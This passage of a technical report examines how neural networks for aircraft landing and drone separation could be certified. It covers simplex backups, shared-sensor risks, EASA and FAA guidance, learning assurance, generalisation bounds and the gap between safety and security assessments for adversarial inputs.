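A monitor can hand control to a conventional backup program instead of correcting the network, a design called a simplex architecture. The network flies the aircraft in normal conditions, and a simple switch transfers control when the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can all be small enough to verify by ordinary methods, so the network does not have to be verified.

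The switch has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. The toy drone is closing on its neighbour at 10 m/s and needs about 15 m to stop closing. If the backup must keep the drones 100 m apart, it has to take over while they are still at least 115 m apart. A possible error of 84 m in the measured distance raises this to 199 m, and each second of delay adds another 10 m. A cautious switch may therefore take control away from the network so often that there is little point in using the network.

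A backup is also useful only if it can cope with the conditions in which it takes over. Modified Voltage Potential, for example, is simple enough to analyse and easier to predict than Vlaskin and colleagues' networks, but it coped less well with position errors. Using it as a backup during satellite interference could therefore make traffic less safe.

#### Shared sensors

A backup can't correct a false position if it relies on the same sensor as the network. On a small drone, the separation network, both of Zongo and Wei's filters and a conventional backup would all use satellite positions from the same receivers. If those positions overstate the distance to a neighbour, changing the program that uses them does not recover the true distance. A different sensor that detects the neighbour directly, such as a radar or camera, might provide it.

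The same problem can affect landing. Dario and colleagues' operating-limits monitor needs the aircraft's position from a sensor such as GPS. If a spoofer shifted the reported position outside the permitted approach area, the monitor would reject every picture, including the correct ones. The aircraft would lose its camera guidance when it needed an alternative to satellite navigation. The geometric check on the runway's corners avoids this by using only the picture and the runway database, but it can't detect a consistent error in the picture.

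#### Close to the ground

On an approach, the usual fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away. This doesn't require an accurate position relative to the runway, so it remains possible when the camera fails. A false alarm wastes time and fuel, and the aircraft may return to the same airport under the same interference. A monitor with frequent false alarms could therefore prevent it from landing at all.

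The go-around becomes less effective in the last seconds before touchdown. An airliner flying at 70 m/s on a 3° path descends at about 3.7 m/s. Suppose it takes two seconds to confirm the alarm and respond, and another three to slow the descent steadily to zero. The aircraft loses about 7 m in the first two seconds and 5.5 m in the next three. If the alarm comes below about 13 m, the wheels will touch the ground before the aircraft climbs. That can still be safe if the aircraft is over the runway and lined up with it, but it may not be, given the position error that caused the alarm.

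The landing monitors are also weakest close to the runway. Valentin and colleagues note that at low altitude the computed position becomes sensitive to small errors in the picture. The runway's corners then leave the camera's view, and the geometric check cannot be done without them. Dario and colleagues' operating limits end about 150 m from the runway, so their monitor would reject every picture taken closer than that.

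Stopping would be a simple fallback for a taxiing aircraft like the one in the GUARDIAN test. At 5 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in about 6 m, although the simulation kept its speed constant. An aircraft about to touch down can't stop and wait for a better image. If it is too low to climb away, it needs a second source of guidance accurate enough to complete the landing, such as radio guidance, a radio altimeter combined with inertial sensors, or a pilot who can see the runway.

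## What regulators and standards bodies require

No landing or separation network can enter civil service until an aviation regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has binding general rules on what that evidence should be. Their regulators have published guidance and settle the details with each applicant.

### European guidance

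The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These AI levels are separate from the software Levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a fault could do. A system that only warns the pilot is at AI Level 1, but its software level can be high if the crew depends on the warning.

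EASA's main guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue (March 2024) covers AI Levels 1 and 2. It is not law, but EASA can apply it to a project through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a product that the ordinary rules do not fully cover. A special condition for small aircraft, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, lists the first issue of the concept paper as advisory material.

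According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only if training ends before the network enters service. It will not accept networks in Level A or B items. Runway detectors and the ACAS Xu networks use supervised learning, but guiding a landing or ordering an avoidance turn would probably put them at Level A or B. The separation networks described earlier use reinforcement learning, so they do not meet the supervised-learning condition. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and AI Level 3.

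Existing guidance requires developers to show that the network is robust to small input changes and adverse conditions, and to quantify how well its test results will apply to new data. Developers choose their own performance measures but must justify them.

EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and sets general specifications for AI Levels 1 and 2. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

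The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples in high-risk systems. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law rather than directly, so this requirement will bind aircraft developers only if aviation rules include it.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy, not a set of requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing procedures wherever they are adequate, start with functions that can do little harm, and first approve networks whose weights stay fixed in service. The FAA settles new questions in issue papers, which record how a particular applicant can comply.

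Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at Level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins documented the operational design domain (ODD), the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The agreement covers the method of approval. The network was not held to looser requirements for being only one component of a larger system.

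The FAA has also listed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. One is sensitivity, which is how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Deliberately chosen input changes can shift the output much further than random ones of the same size, so a developer who measured sensitivity with random noise could report a low figure for a network that is easy to attack.

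Two research reports from 2026 go further than the roadmap, but neither is FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, as well as more research on in-flight monitoring. The other report, on Overarching Properties, proposes a different form of safety argument, described below.

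### The joint standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. Following it will help an applicant only if the regulators endorse it, as they have endorsed DO-178C.

In a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

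The first issue will cover supervised learning up to Level C, for networks that do not change in service. A second issue is to add reinforcement learning. The draft does not cover information security, but in July 2025 the EUROCAE side of the committee approved a subgroup to examine that gap.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. This matters for robustness because a developer can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a network with harmful inputs that nobody has found.

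### Learning assurance for a runway detector

Both EASA's guidance and the draft standard rely on learning assurance, a development process meant to find and correct errors in what a network has learned. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that EASA and the landing-aid developer Daedalean worked out together. Engineers call it the W-shaped process because it adds a second V to the traditional V-shaped diagram of design and verification. The table lists its steps, and the last column gives evidence that a runway detector's developer could offer at each one.

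| Step | What the developer does | Possible robustness evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set requirements | Defines the ODD and the required performance | Limits on the glare, blur and pixel changes that the detector must withstand |
| 2. Manage the data | Collects, labels and divides the pictures | Counts for each combination of distance, light, weather and runway type |
| 3. Plan and train | Chooses the measures and candidate designs, then selects one network | None yet, though adversarial training happens here |
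| 4. Verify the trained network | Tests it on new pictures and studies its failures | Results on degraded and attacked pictures, and any proofs |
| 5. Implement it | Converts it for the aircraft's computer | A record of each simplification and its effect |
| 6. Verify it on that computer | Measures accuracy, running time and memory use | The tests from step 4 again |
| 7. Check data and learning | Has independent reviewers examine how the team used the data | Confirmation that no test picture influenced training |

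Steps 4 and 6 produce most of the robustness evidence, but its value depends on the limits set in step 1. If those limits cover only fog and random noise, a detector can pass even if no one has searched for the most harmful change. A stronger case would state a perturbation budget ε, report the worst result that projected gradient descent (PGD) found within it, and include proofs of robustness for as many images as the solver could handle.

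Repeating the tests on the aircraft's computer is especially important for attacked pictures. Suppose the detector reports a runway when its score is at least 0.5, and the conversion in step 5 lowers every score by up to 0.01. The detector will still report the runway in a clear picture that scored 0.95, but it may miss the runway in an attacked picture that scored 0.505. Tests on clear pictures alone would not reveal this loss of robustness.

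The process also has to split the training and test pictures by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues did. If pictures of the same runway appear in both sets, a detector can do well on the test by learning what that runway looks like.

### Arguments from generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform in service than in tests. The first project by EASA and Daedalean used camera-based landing to study how such bounds, together with monitoring and filtering, could support a safety assessment. One of the simplest bounds, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a finished network tested on n independent pictures. With 95% confidence,

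true failure rate ≤ test failure rate + √(1.5 / n)

With 10,000 pictures, the extra term is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that failed on 1% of them would fail on at most 2.2% of pictures in service.

The pictures must be independent, but successive pictures from one flight are not. Daedalean's errors had to be about three seconds, or 18 pictures, apart to count as unrelated, so 10,000 pictures from continuous flight count as only about 560 independent ones, and the extra term rises to 5.2 points. Even 560 may be too high, because a runway with misleading markings can cause the same error on every approach. For that kind of error, the number of different runways matters more than the number of pictures.

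The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the test pictures to choose the network. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several candidates on the same pictures can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer carefully controls this reuse. One correction is to make the bound hold for all candidates at once. For 100 candidates and 10,000 independent pictures, this raises the extra term from 1.2 to about 2 percentage points.

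A bound based only on the training pictures is much harder to obtain, because training in effect chooses among all the networks the weights could describe. Daedalean's runway-geometry network has about 2.25 million weights. At 32 bits each, they could describe 2 to the power of 72 million networks. A simple bound covering all of them would need about 250 billion pictures to reduce the extra term to one percentage point. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but separate test pictures are still the more practical source of evidence.

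An attacker breaks the assumption that pictures in service come from the same distribution as the test pictures, with each kind equally likely in both. A failure rate of 2.2% is an average over ordinary pictures, so it sets no limit on failures on pictures that an attacker has chosen or altered. Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the intended distribution an essential prerequisite for the guarantee. But this check has to recognise adversarial inputs, and the runtime monitors described earlier have not been shown to do that reliably.

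A developer could partly repair the argument by counting a picture as a success only if a solver proves that no change within ε misleads the network. If 9,900 of 10,000 independent test pictures passed, at least 97.8% of pictures in service would be robust to such changes, with 95% confidence. This guarantee would hold only if the scenes in service came from the same distribution as the test pictures. At six pictures a second, the remaining pictures, up to 2.2%, could give an attacker a vulnerable one about every eight seconds on average. Current solvers also cannot handle a full-size runway detector.

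### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering another route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. Instead of following a fixed list of activities, the developer argues that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the aircraft and its users need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions.
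- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond what the defined behaviour requires has no unacceptable effect.

An argument-based approach could suit a neural network because the developer does not have to trace each weight to a requirement, but must still have evidence for every premise.

Engineers at GE tested the approach with FAA sponsorship. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centreline after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by cameras on the nose and both wings, and the flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. The task resembles TaxiNet's, but the researchers assume Level A so that they can test the argument on a function whose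 failure could be catastrophic. Their earlier trial used a Level D function.

Paul and colleagues argue that a safety case must connect a network's accuracy, robustness and training data to the hazards for the whole aircraft, since studying the network in isolation is not enough. They consider the results promising but say the method needs more work before it is practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

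The phrase "foreseeable operating conditions" is the weak point when an attacker is involved. If the developer lists only natural variations in light, weather and runway markings, the argument for correctness does not cover images with calculated pixel changes. Adding an attacker to the list would require evidence of correctness under every change the attacker could make. At Level A, this would require proofs that are available only for small networks and limited conditions.

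Innocuity does not fill this gap. The weights that respond to real runway markings may also respond to a false pattern, so there is no unnecessary part to remove.

Multiple cameras help if one lens is dirty or one cable fails. But networks trained on similar pictures may share a weakness, and a marking on the runway could then mislead all of them. A safety assessment that treats their errors as independent would underestimate this risk.

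### Between safety and security

Aviation standards treat deliberate electronic interference separately from accidental faults. The main security standard is DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), which RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2014. Developers identify the electronic routes into an aircraft system, work out how an intruder could use each one to cause a hazard, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. They take the severity of each hazard from the safety assessment. Attacks do not happen at a steady random rate, so developers judge how difficult an attack would be instead of calculating a probability per flight hour.

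The standard covers intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, which includes malware and forged data but not physical attacks or radio jamming. It clearly covers an attacker changing pixels inside the aircraft's computer. False satellite positions and false traffic broadcasts count as forged data, even though they arrive through receivers meant to accept outside signals.

A printed patch beside the runway is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, the security standard does not apply, because the attacker has not entered any electronic system and the camera correctly records what is in front of it. The safety assessment may also omit the patch, because a patch is neither a fault nor an ordinary operating condition. A similar pattern that occurred by chance, such as a shadow or a repair to the asphalt, would belong in the safety assessment.

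The two processes also produce different evidence. A security assessment can show that an outsider is unlikely to reach the camera's data cable, but it does not normally measure how much the network's output would change if someone did. Learning assurance can measure that change, though its tests may cover only natural disturbances.

EASA's concept paper partly closes the gap with security objectives that require developers to identify threats specific to machine learning and verify the protection against them. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how operators of systems already in service will detect cyber threats and misuse. The draft joint standard leaves this work to its new subgroup.

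Developers could connect the two processes through the threat model. Security engineers would estimate how much an attacker can change an input, such as 60 m in a reported position, and the network's developers would use that figure as κ in their tests and proofs. Without this link, each team could finish its work assuming that the other had dealt with adversarial inputs.

### Approvals so far

At least one neural network has been approved for a safety-related function on an aircraft. In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, announced that it had approved a runway-overrun alert for an Embraer aircraft, together with a special condition for AI. The system warns pilots if the aircraft may not stop on the runway. It uses small networks with fixed weights because they calculate quickly and need little memory. It is at AI Level 1 and cannot move the controls. ANAC did not announce the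 system's software level.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first approval, followed by traffic detection. EASA has since approved a runway-overrun alert for Embraer's E2 airliner, after certification by ANAC, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). This is probably the same system, though AIN refers only to "predictive algorithms".

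Daedalean's traffic-detection system is the closest known candidate for approval among networks that work from camera images. Its intended software level is C (AIN, 2025). In October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described a joint review by the FAA and EASA. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager later suggested a traffic-detection system could gain approval in early 2026. A search found no announcement of such an approval, and no approved network that guides a landing, keeps aircraft apart or orders avoidance manoeuvres.

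### How strict the rules should be

Industry wants requirements that depend on what a network does and how much harm it could cause. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, add that the FAA and EASA need to agree on a common process. Otherwise, they argue, the cost of certifying each product twice would probably keep machine learning, and any safety benefits it offers, out of aircraft. EASA also supports proportionate rules and suggests, for example, that a software tool may need no separate qualification if someone independently checks all its results.

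The number of test hours needed supports this position. A failure that would significantly reduce safety margins usually corresponds to Level C, and its maximum rate on an airliner is normally one in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft could do that in 300 hours each, but showing that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures would take each of them 342 years of flight. Testing can therefore provide much of the evidence for a warning system but very little for a network that lands an airliner.

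Sceptics argue that good average performance does not meet aviation standards. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that engineers must also establish a network's limits and show that it remains safe in rare weather, after unusual equipment failures and with incomplete sensor data. These conditions are hard to specify in advance, which is a good reason to keep networks out of Level A and B functions for now, but a weaker reason to reject an alert that pilots can check against other information.

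Deliberate attacks complicate the plan to start with low-risk functions and expand as experience grows. Software levels reflect the harm a fault could do, not how easily someone could cause it. An advisory network could therefore be easy to mislead, and years of service without a failure would not reveal this if nobody had tried.
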